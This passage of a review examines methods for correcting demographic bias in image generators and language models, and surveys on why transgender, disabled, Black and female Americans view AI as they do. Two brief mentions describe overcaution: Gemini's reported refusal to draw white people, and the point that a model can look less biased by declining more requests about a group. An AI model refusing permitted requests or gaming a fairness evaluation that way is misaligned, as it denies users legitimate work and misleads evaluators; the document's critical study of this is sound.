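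Raghavan did not specify which images were wrong. Gizmodo (2024) reported Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as an apparent refusal to draw white people, and Digit.fyi mentioned an Asian Nazi soldier and a female Pope. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026), a position paper, attributes the errors to software that altered users' prompts. Google's account refers only to "tuning", so it does not confirm this.

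In August 2024, Google announced that it would again let users generate pictures of people, using a new model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying customers using English. Google's *New in Gemini* cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It did not explain the technical changes, so outsiders cannot tell how the new version determines when to show a range of people.

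The episode shows that a correction can meet one goal and fail another. Equal shares of each racial group would make a picture of German soldiers in 1943 historically inaccurate. The prompt "a hair stylist" has no such constraint, but a correction could still plausibly aim for either equal shares of men and women or the 92% women in US labour figures.

Better engineering can't determine which of these goals is right. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method for keeping a generator's output at any chosen distribution, but leaves open which distribution is fair.

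### Five corrections on newer generators

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on two generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Their own method, also called FairFlow, first finds the few layers of the network that most affect how gender and race appear. To find these layers, the researchers took one layer's output from, for example, a prompt for a woman engineer, inserted it while the model was drawing a man, and measured how much the picture changed. FairFlow then adds a learned adjustment at these layers early in image generation, without changing the model itself.

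The test used 100 occupations and six pictures of each. The score for balance was:

balance = 1 − (sum of |pᵢ − 1/k|) / (2 × (1 − 1/k))

Here k is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of pictures showing group i. A score of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means only one group appears. The last column gives a program's rating of picture quality after the gender correction.

| Method | Gender, FLUX | Race, FLUX | Gender, SD 3 | Race, SD 3 | Quality, SD 3 |
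|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.749 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.484 |
| Identity added to the encoded prompt (Weak Guidance) | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.748 |
| Encoded prompt made more neutral (FairImagen) | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.719 |
| Model's internal numbers changed (BiasNeuron) | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
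| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.739 |

For gender, FLUX's uncorrected score corresponds to a split of about 96/4, and FairFlow's to 70/30. The correction may be closer to complete than that suggests. If the score is averaged over occupations, a generator that chose each person's gender with a fair coin toss would score only about 0.69, because six tosses seldom split evenly.

Adding instructions to the prompt gave the best gender balance on Stable Diffusion 3 but cut picture quality by about a third. Chen and colleagues call this method "FairDiffusion", though they only added words to the prompt, whereas Friedrich's original method steered the image generation itself. The loss of quality is therefore not evidence against Friedrich's method.

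FairFlow had small side effects when it corrected one trait, but when it corrected gender and race together on Stable Diffusion 3, the quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.670. On 200 prompts unrelated to bias, a combined score for quality and accuracy stayed at or above 94% of the model's original level.

The ranking of methods is less certain than the improvement, since researchers tend to report that their own method performs best. *FairImagen* (2025) reports better fairness than every comparable method it tested, with a modest loss of accuracy and picture quality, but it ranked near the bottom in Chen's comparison. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) also reports more varied gender and race in FLUX's pictures of several professions, with the pictures matching the profession about as well as before.

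These corrections bring the shares of each gender and race closer to equal. The results don't show whether the corrected models draw disabled or transgender people more often or portray them better.

### What happens to the other groups

Studies of language models have tested for side effects more directly. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used preference tuning to reduce gender bias in three small models, then tested them on other traits using BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, then asks who is a bad teacher. The right answer is that nobody can tell, except in versions where the text supplies the answer.

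The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after tuning when the text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The researchers had kept the gender questions in the table out of the training.

| Trait | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 |
| Race or ethnicity | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 |
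| Disability | 76.9 → 79.1 | 50.8 → 46.8 | 91.1 → 95.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 67.8 | 96.3 → 94.2 |
| Physical appearance | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

The correction worked for gender and helped with race. But all three models became worse on physical appearance, and Llama also became worse on disability and sexual orientation. Qwen's small changes deserve less weight because the published results for it include an impossible p-value of 1.611 (a probability can't exceed 1).

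When the text did supply the answer, accuracy rose for every trait in every model. The tuning may have made the models more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the text supports an answer but lowers it otherwise. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes, since a wrong answer could name either person. The study therefore shows that tuning for one group can make answers about another less reliable, but it is weaker evidence that prejudice against the other group grew.

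A broader study found side effects more often than successes. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four corrections to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion and profession in turn. Their main score combined bias with coherence:

score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 means no preference. C is the percentage in which it prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one. The score improved significantly for the targeted trait in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, but worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on other traits.

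A model's overall score can fall even when the model becomes less biased. For example, if a correction lowers S from 60 to 52 and C from 90 to 70, the model is less stereotyped, but its score falls from 72 to 67. On the stereotype measure alone, editing the model's internal numbers reduced the targeted preference in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for adding an instruction to avoid bias.

All ten models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and only three were tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, which probably put the added instruction at a disadvantage. Critics have also questioned whether some of the benchmark's sentences capture harmful stereotypes. Chand and colleagues give good reason to test every group after a correction, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often corrections would cause side effects in a current chatbot.

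### Whether correction reaches covert bias

Hofmann's dialect experiments and the tests by Zhao and colleagues found that hidden bias survived preference tuning. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that hidden bias can even grow. The study compared Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training. Explicit bias against Black people was 49.6% in the version without it and 8.13% in the aligned version, but the aligned version was more biased in a word-matching test like the one Bai's team used.

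When the researchers used names associated with each race instead, the aligned model gave the biased answer 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice. The paper suggests that alignment had led the model to read "black" and "white" as colours when the context was unclear, so it did not apply what it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. This makes the increase less alarming as evidence about how the model treats people, but it also shows that a correction can miss a bias when race is not obvious.

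The order of training may also matter. *Aligning to What?* (2025) tested whether training on human feedback reduces overt and covert racial bias, and found that training on example answers first seemed to make a model's biases harder to change. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced hidden associations in some models but not others, so covert bias can be reduced in at least some cases.

### Comparing one test with another

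Vladimirova and colleagues argue that unfairness persists mainly because researchers test for it in incompatible ways, not because they lack methods to correct it. Their main example is an audit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They measured how often each group's texts contained words from a list of stereotypes. The highest rate for any group was 23% in stories, 13% in accounts of workplace incidents, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants and 4% in hiring memos. An auditor using a 5% threshold would pass the model only on the hiring memos.

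This is good evidence that the kind of prompt matters, but weaker evidence about bias between groups, because all four groups exceeded 5% in stories. A model that uses stereotyped words equally often for every group may be offensive, but it doesn't treat one group worse than another.

The paper's other tests are smaller. In one, the researchers asked Mistral's chatbot to guess whether Philippe or Elena was the manager. With one set of hints and a low temperature, it chose Elena 25 times out of 50 and Philippe 13 times. At a higher temperature, it chose Philippe 14 times and Elena 13. The paper says the preference reversed, but a difference of one answer is too small to show that. The researchers also made 16 Stable Diffusion pictures for each of four occupational prompts and judged them by eye. More than 85% of the pictures for high-status jobs showed men who looked white. These results illustrate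 a familiar pattern but can't measure it precisely or show whether a correction worked.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" as a remedy. Developers would use it to disclose their prompts, settings, groups and scoring. They would also report how often the model refused to answer for each group, because a model can appear less biased by declining more requests about a group. The researchers accept that developers could still choose prompts that make their model look good, and that a card cannot settle which groups or harms should count.

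Developers' own documents reportedly vary widely in how they cover bias. OpenAI's GPT-5 report includes a BBQ test, Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro emphasises safety and review processes, and DeepSeek 3's report says little or nothing about bias. BBQ covers nine traits, including disability, religion and sexual orientation, but its questions usually name the groups, so it mainly tests overt bias. A combined score can also hide a decline on some questions. In Paraschou's study, Llama's overall accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose from 62.8% to 65.7% after tuning, but its accuracy on those that didn't give enough information to answer fell by 14 points.

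## Do marginalised groups view AI more negatively, and why?

At least in the United States, transgender, nonbinary and disabled people tend to view AI less favourably than other people, and women view it less favourably than men. But Black Americans were more positive than white Americans in one survey, and less negative but more often unsure in a much larger one. Researchers have proposed many reasons for these differences but have tested few of them.

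### The Michigan survey

The most direct evidence comes from a University of Michigan team led by Oliver Haimson. While the team was studying how transgender people understand augmented reality, participants kept raising doubts about AI unprompted, according to The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*. The researchers then surveyed 742 people in the United States about AI.

The survey reported in Haimson's *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (2025) added extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and racial minority people to a nationally representative sample. A random sample of a few hundred would include very few nonbinary respondents, so these additions make comparisons between groups possible. They also mean that the average of all 742 respondents is not the national average. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Marginalized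 Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the whole survey nationally representative, but only part of the sample is.

The researchers asked people how positively they saw AI, whether they planned to use it, and whether they thought it would make their life or work better. The answers measure how favourably people view AI overall, not whether they believe it is biased. The table gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more positive.

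| Group | Average attitude |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | 3.84 |
| Transgender people | 4.12 |
| Disabled people | 4.68 |
| Women | 4.96 |
| Black people | 5.26 |
| Men | 5.32 |

Four of these figures appear in Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), an article on a regional news site. The figures for disabled and Black people come from OwnYourAI's *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S*, a software vendor's summary. It reports that disabled people scored 0.46 points lower than non-disabled people, and that Black people scored 0.52 points higher than white people. The summary gives the same averages as Thumbwind for nonbinary people, transgender people and women, but its figures are less certain because it also puts nonbinary people only 0.52 points below cisgender men, which its own table contradicts.

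The midpoint of the scale is 4, and only nonbinary people scored below it on average, by a small margin. For the other groups, "more negative" means less positive. Nonbinary people scored about 1.5 points lower than men, while women scored only about 0.4 points lower.

A nonbinary person may also be transgender and neurodivergent, so adding up the gaps would wrongly treat each identity as lowering the score separately. This overlap could also affect the comparison by race. If the extra transgender and nonbinary respondents were mostly white, they would have lowered the white average.

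Thumbwind reports that the differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for income, education and exposure to technology. This makes it less likely that the results merely reflect differences in income or familiarity with computers. The reported adjustments do not include age or politics, which are both related to views of AI.

Among disabled people, those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions were particularly negative about AI, so the average for all disabled people is a poor guide to the views of, for example, a blind person who uses AI to describe photographs.

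### Race in a national survey

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the answers by race.

| Group | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
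| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

White adults were the most likely to expect a negative effect, but Black adults were no more likely than white adults to expect a positive one. Black adults gave 8 points fewer negative answers than white adults, but 6 points more "not sure" answers and 2 points more "equally both" answers. Among people who had an opinion, 49% of white adults and 43% of Black adults expected a negative effect, so uncertainty explains some, but not most, of the gap.

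Answers about people's own lives followed a similar pattern. A third of white adults expected AI to affect them badly, compared with 26% of Black adults. About a fifth of each group expected it to affect them well, and 27% of Black adults were unsure, compared with 18% of white adults.

This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an average on a seven-point scale rises when fewer people give low answers, even if no more people give high ones. Still, it is safer to describe Black Americans as less negative about AI, since Pew's figures don't support the stronger claim that they are more positive.

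Asian adults were the only group more likely to expect a positive effect than a negative one. They were also more likely to use chatbots daily (47%, compared with 20% of white and 24% of Black adults). Gottfried and colleagues report that this pattern holds after accounting for gender, age, income and education, though the survey covered only Asian adults who speak English. They do not say whether the smaller gap between Black and white adults also holds.

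### Women and men

The same survey found a clear gender gap, which Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) describes.

| Expected effect of AI | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| On society: negative | 36% | 43% |
| On society: positive | 22% | 11% |
| On society: not sure | 12% | 15% |
| On themselves: negative | 27% | 33% |
| On themselves: positive | 29% | 17% |
| On themselves: not sure | 16% | 22% |

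Women and men differed more over AI's benefits than its harms. Women were half as likely as men to expect benefit, and 7 percentage points more likely to expect harm to society. Many women use chatbots despite this scepticism. The share of women who had used one rose from 28% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, while the share of men rose from 39% to 50%. Men were still more likely to use one every day (27%, compared with 20% of women).

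European studies have found a similar divide. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) cites a study of Swedish university students in which men used chatbots more, liked them more and had fewer concerns. In Denmark, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work.

Women's views also depend on what AI is used for. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, all eight discussion groups were positive about AI in breast screening, and some women were excited about it. They hoped it would find more cancers and do so faster. Their acceptance was conditional, but a general question about "AI" would not have predicted it.

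### Gender identity and sexuality

Lesbian, gay and bisexual people who are not transgender may have views of AI closer to the majority's. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people in August and September 2026 about how they felt about chatbots. Of the transgender respondents, 33.3% felt positive, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else.

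Those percentages correspond to 7 of 21 people, 29 of 40 and 10 of 12. The difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. The transgender result is too far from the others for chance to be a likely explanation, but part of the gap could be a difference between countries. The first round of recruitment was international and found too few transgender people, so the researchers limited the second round to the United States and searched harder for them. A larger share of the transgender respondents may therefore have been American.

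Hobbs and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found substantial differences, even though the two were similar in age and sex. The percentages from the LGBTQ+ survey therefore can't be generalised to the whole population. The survey is valuable for the reasons people wrote down, which large polls seldom collect.

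### Harm people have met or heard about

Haimson's main explanation is that marginalised people are wary of AI because it has harmed them. The university's announcement cites facial recognition that misgenders transgender people, policing software that leads to unjust arrests, and medical systems designed without disabled people in mind. This explanation is plausible, but the published accounts of the survey don't include a test of whether people who had encountered such systems viewed AI more negatively than people who hadn't. The examples also don't include chatbots or image generators.

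Brookings' *Beyond the blank slate*, a study of Black women's trust in AI, reports that closeness to "tech-related trauma", such as discriminatory hiring software or biased facial recognition, strongly predicted negative feelings about AI. It is unclear which causes which, since someone who already distrusts AI may be quicker to recognise that it caused a bad experience.

Experience alone also can't explain the differences between groups. Researchers have documented racial bias in AI at least as thoroughly as bias against disabled people, yet Black respondents in Haimson's survey were more positive about AI than white respondents.

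People may also be reacting to what they have read about bias. Haimson suggests this, writing that AI systems can reinforce discrimination "and people notice". The written answers that Hobbs and colleagues collected offer little evidence that this is a main reason. Only two participants explicitly cited the model's social bias as a reason for avoiding it. More worried that chatbots flatter the user, or that relying on AI would weaken their own thinking. Six of the 13 participants with negative views rejected AI altogether, without citing a particular tool or experience. One transgender woman who had never used a chatbot wrote that the idea horrified her.

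Several participants chose chatbots because they thought people were more biased. One lesbian respondent, who lived in a rural, religious area and was considering whether she was nonbinary, expected better information from a chatbot than from anyone she met in daily life. She may be right about her neighbours, but it is difficult for a single user to see covert bias in a chatbot.

A few people do notice bias when they use AI. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), a survey of 100 people, one respondent said he told ChatGPT about some symptoms and its answer began by calling him a Black male, though he had never mentioned his race. An experience like that might change someone's view of AI more than a published audit would, but one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

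### Being sorted into categories

Nonbinary people were the most negative of all, and Haimson has a separate explanation for this. AI works by placing things in boxes, Haimson told The Advocate, whereas being nonbinary often means refusing to fit one of two. Many multiracial participants also had reservations, which Haimson sees as the same reaction.

This is a proposed explanation rather than a measured result. The averages support it slightly, because nonbinary people scored 0.28 points lower than transgender people as a group, which includes trans men and trans women. A better test would be to ask people how much they mind being classified, then check whether those who mind most also like AI least.

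The explanation fits some systems better than others. Face-recognition software that can output only "male" or "female" will misclassify any nonbinary person, while a chatbot can use whatever words and pronouns a person asks for. Even so, developers often train generative models on labelled data, and researchers sometimes remove nonbinary labels. Guilbeault's team, for example, replaced its workers' "non-binary" answers with "male" or "female". Nonbinary people therefore have some grounds to suspect that such systems don't account for them, whether or not that suspicion explains the survey result.

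### Privacy, surveillance and consent

In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about seven in ten adults predicted that AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% predicted that it would make it more secure. Because this worry is so common, it can explain a gap between groups only if some groups feel it more strongly or have more to lose.

Some LGBTQ+ people have more to lose if their conversations with chatbots are exposed. One transgender man who otherwise liked chatbots told Hobbs and colleagues that he would not discuss his gender with one, in case the government was using it to track transgender people. He called this "conspiracy stuff" but preferred not to leave a record. A company leak could also reveal that he is transgender to people he had chosen not to tell.

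For other participants, the wish for privacy was a reason to use chatbots. Those who had not come out to friends or family could ask about their sexuality without anyone they knew finding out. Participants volunteered these reasons, and Hobbs and colleagues did not test whether privacy fears account for the lower ratings among transgender people.

Surveillance may matter more for racial differences in attitudes to AI. Emotion AI is software that tries to infer people's feelings from signals such as their faces or voices. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard*, people of colour were generally more comfortable with it than white people were, except in contexts such as public spaces and job interviews. This suggests that the same people can welcome a technology in one setting and object to it in another. In both public spaces and job interviews, someone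 else is watching and it is difficult to refuse.

Haimson also emphasises consent, since employers and hospitals can use AI on people who never agreed to it and may not know about it. This is again the researcher's interpretation, but it has some support from people who object to how developers obtain their data. The title of *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, expresses that objection. An artist can object on these grounds even if they believe the resulting model is fair.

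### Jobs, age and politics

Some explanations, such as expected job losses, have nothing to do with bias. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that this view had become more common in every age group since 2024, rising from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Pew did not test whether this expectation explains the attitudes of any marginalised group.

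Expecting job losses does not fully explain the difference between young and old. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults aged 30 to 49 were just as likely as younger adults to expect job losses, at 74%. Yet only 39% of them thought AI would be bad for society, compared with 48% of adults under 30. Among people over 65, 35% thought so and another 21% were unsure.

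That finding also suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the main reason people dislike AI. Adults under 30 are the most negative, even though two thirds of them use chatbots, compared with 23% of those over 65. Among Asian adults, by contrast, heavy use goes with favourable views.

Age might explain some of the scepticism among transgender and nonbinary people if those in the Michigan survey were younger than the other respondents, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Young adults were 13 points more likely than the oldest adults to expect harm to society, a moderate difference, while the gap between nonbinary people and men in the Michigan survey was a quarter of the scale's full range. The two measures aren't directly comparable, so this is a rough judgement. In the Brookings study, age had no significant correlation with negative feelings about AI.

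Age doesn't explain the racial difference in attitudes to AI. Black Americans are younger on average than white Americans, so age alone would make them more negative about AI.

The link between politics and views of AI has changed over time. In an older study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, more conservative people saw more risk in using AI for medical diagnoses and driverless cars. By February 2026, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans on some questions. Pew found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up 20 points since 2024, while the figure for Republicans had fallen from 70% to 61%. A Republican president took office in between, so part of this probably reflects views of the government more than views of AI. But 65% of Democrats also had little or no confidence in AI companies,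 compared with 53% of Republicans, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier.

Most Black voters support Democrats, so party loyalty should make Black Americans more sceptical than white Americans, but the result is again the opposite. Politics could contribute to the scepticism of transgender people, many of whom have reason to distrust the current government. However, Haimson's team published in June 2025 and probably collected its answers before much of the shift between the parties.

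### Why women are more cautious

Researchers have tested explanations for the gender gap more thoroughly than explanations for gaps between other groups. Earlier work mostly attributed the gender gap to differences in skills, confidence and jobs. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women also give more weight than men to AI's risks to society, and that this is a reasonable response to real problems rather than timidity.

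In a British government survey of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, it exceeded 45 percentage points. That subgroup is narrow, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general pattern.

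The researchers then trained separate programs to predict AI use among women and among men. Perceived risk to society was among the strongest predictors for women and mattered less for men. Worried men seem more willing than worried women to use AI anyway, so the gap in use is not only a difference in how many worry.

The researchers also matched similar people from the two years and found that greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with a larger rise in use among women than among men. But the survey questioned different people each year, so it can't show that any individual woman started to use AI because she became more optimistic. Using a chatbot may instead make people less worried about it. The study is also about use, not attitudes, and Pew's figures show that women can catch up with men in overall use and remain more sceptical.

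General caution may shape people's views of AI before they have any experience with it. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed American adults and found that concern about AI was related to trust in science, experience with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and support for the precautionary principle. This principle holds that society should restrain a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. The study of conservatism also found that women saw significantly more risk than men in every use of AI it covered.

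*Gender differences in artificial intelligence* measured anxiety about AI directly. Women reported more of it than men did, as well as less positive attitudes, less use of AI and lower self-rated knowledge of it. The researchers interpret the anxiety as partly the result of stereotypes that discourage women from technical subjects and a shortage of role models.

None of these studies shows that women are more sceptical because AI is biased against women. In Britain, the gender gap is widest for concerns about mental health and the environment, which affect everyone. On questions about using AI to make decisions about people, women and men can differ very little. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, only 14.3% of women and 17.4% of men were comfortable with AI in hiring, a difference far too small to be meaningful in a survey of 100 people.

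### Why many Black Americans are hopeful

Haimson's team expected people of colour to be more negative about AI but found the opposite, and other surveys support this finding. JFF, an American non-profit that works on education and employment, surveyed people aged 16 and over in November 2024. JFF's *AI for Black Workers & Learners* (2025) reports above-average optimism about AI among Black respondents, and JFF (2025) reports that 53% of them used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 39% of all respondents. Pew's more recent figures show a much smaller difference in chatbot use, with 49% of Black adults and 46% of white adults using chatbots at all.

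Thumbwind mentions the theory of "Black optimism", which holds that marginalised people may treat technology as a source of power despite the obstacles they face. Haimson writes more cautiously of a "pragmatic or hopeful openness" and calls for further research. Both ideas describe the finding as much as they explain it.

A more specific explanation is that people compare AI with the treatment they already get. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, in *Promise or Peril?*, held workshops with 18 Black adults about AI in health care. The participants were cautiously optimistic, partly because they thought AI could offer a second opinion and make an unjust system somewhat fairer. A patient who expects a doctor to take her pain less seriously may welcome a flawed program if she thinks its flaws are smaller than the doctor's. The lesbian respondent in the rural area reasoned similarly about her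 neighbours.

On this account, a person can know that AI is biased and still favour it because the alternative is a biased human. Some recent hiring audits make this comparison plausible, since chatbots treated Black candidates no worse than employers do, or even favoured them, although other systems penalised them. But workshops with 18 people can only suggest the explanation. A survey could test it by asking the same people how fairly they expect a doctor and an AI to treat them.

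It also makes a prediction that does not always hold. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* calls race an inconsistent predictor of attitudes and cites a 2023 study in which Black respondents were less likely than others to choose an AI system over a human provider. People can evidently hope that AI will improve health care without wanting it to replace a person.

Mixed feelings may explain some of this. Haimson suggests that future research look at how Black people balance criticism of AI with optimism about it. On a scale from negative to positive, someone who feels both would score near the middle, as would someone with no opinion. The large share of Black adults who told Pew they were not sure may include both kinds of people.

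### Attitudes as evidence of harm

The scepticism of transgender and disabled people is not a reliable measure of how much AI harms them. In the racial figures, white Americans have the most negative attitudes to AI, but the audits do not suggest that it harms them more than other racial groups.

One reason for the mismatch is that people rarely see evidence of bias. A rejected job applicant doesn't know what score the same CV would have received under another name, and a patient doesn't see the advice a chatbot would have given someone richer. Ordinary users have no reason to send the same request under two identities and compare the answers. Bias that denies people jobs or treatment can therefore leave their attitudes unchanged, while an insulting picture may change them at once even if it does them no material harm.

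People also have different things in mind when they answer. When Pew asked which technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. A low rating might reflect fear of unemployment, dislike of a company or concern about the climate. No survey described here separates concern about bias from these other reasons.

Favourable attitudes are equally poor evidence that a system is safe. According to Thumbwind, Haimson's team warns that optimism among Black respondents does not cancel the disproportionate harm they may face, especially in policing and hiring. If a screening tool marked down Black applicants, Black Americans' favourable views of AI would not justify an employer's use of it.

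Attitudes show whether people are willing to have AI used on them, which matters even when the system works well. A patient who distrusts a hospital's software may hold back information or stay away. A job applicant who must accept AI screening has not meaningfully agreed to it, however accurate it is. Haimson therefore recommends that employers and health services disclose when they use AI and let people opt out without a penalty. Many people also want outside checks. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, 81.4% of respondents agreed that AI systems should undergo equity audits before release.

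A right to opt out of AI is most useful to people who have an alternative. Participants told Hobbs and colleagues that they used chatbots because they couldn't afford a therapist, or because nobody around them would understand. One had been suicidal and said that the chatbot had suggested many ways to seek help. Many of those who relied on AI because they lacked money would have preferred a professional, so their use of it is weak evidence that they trust it.
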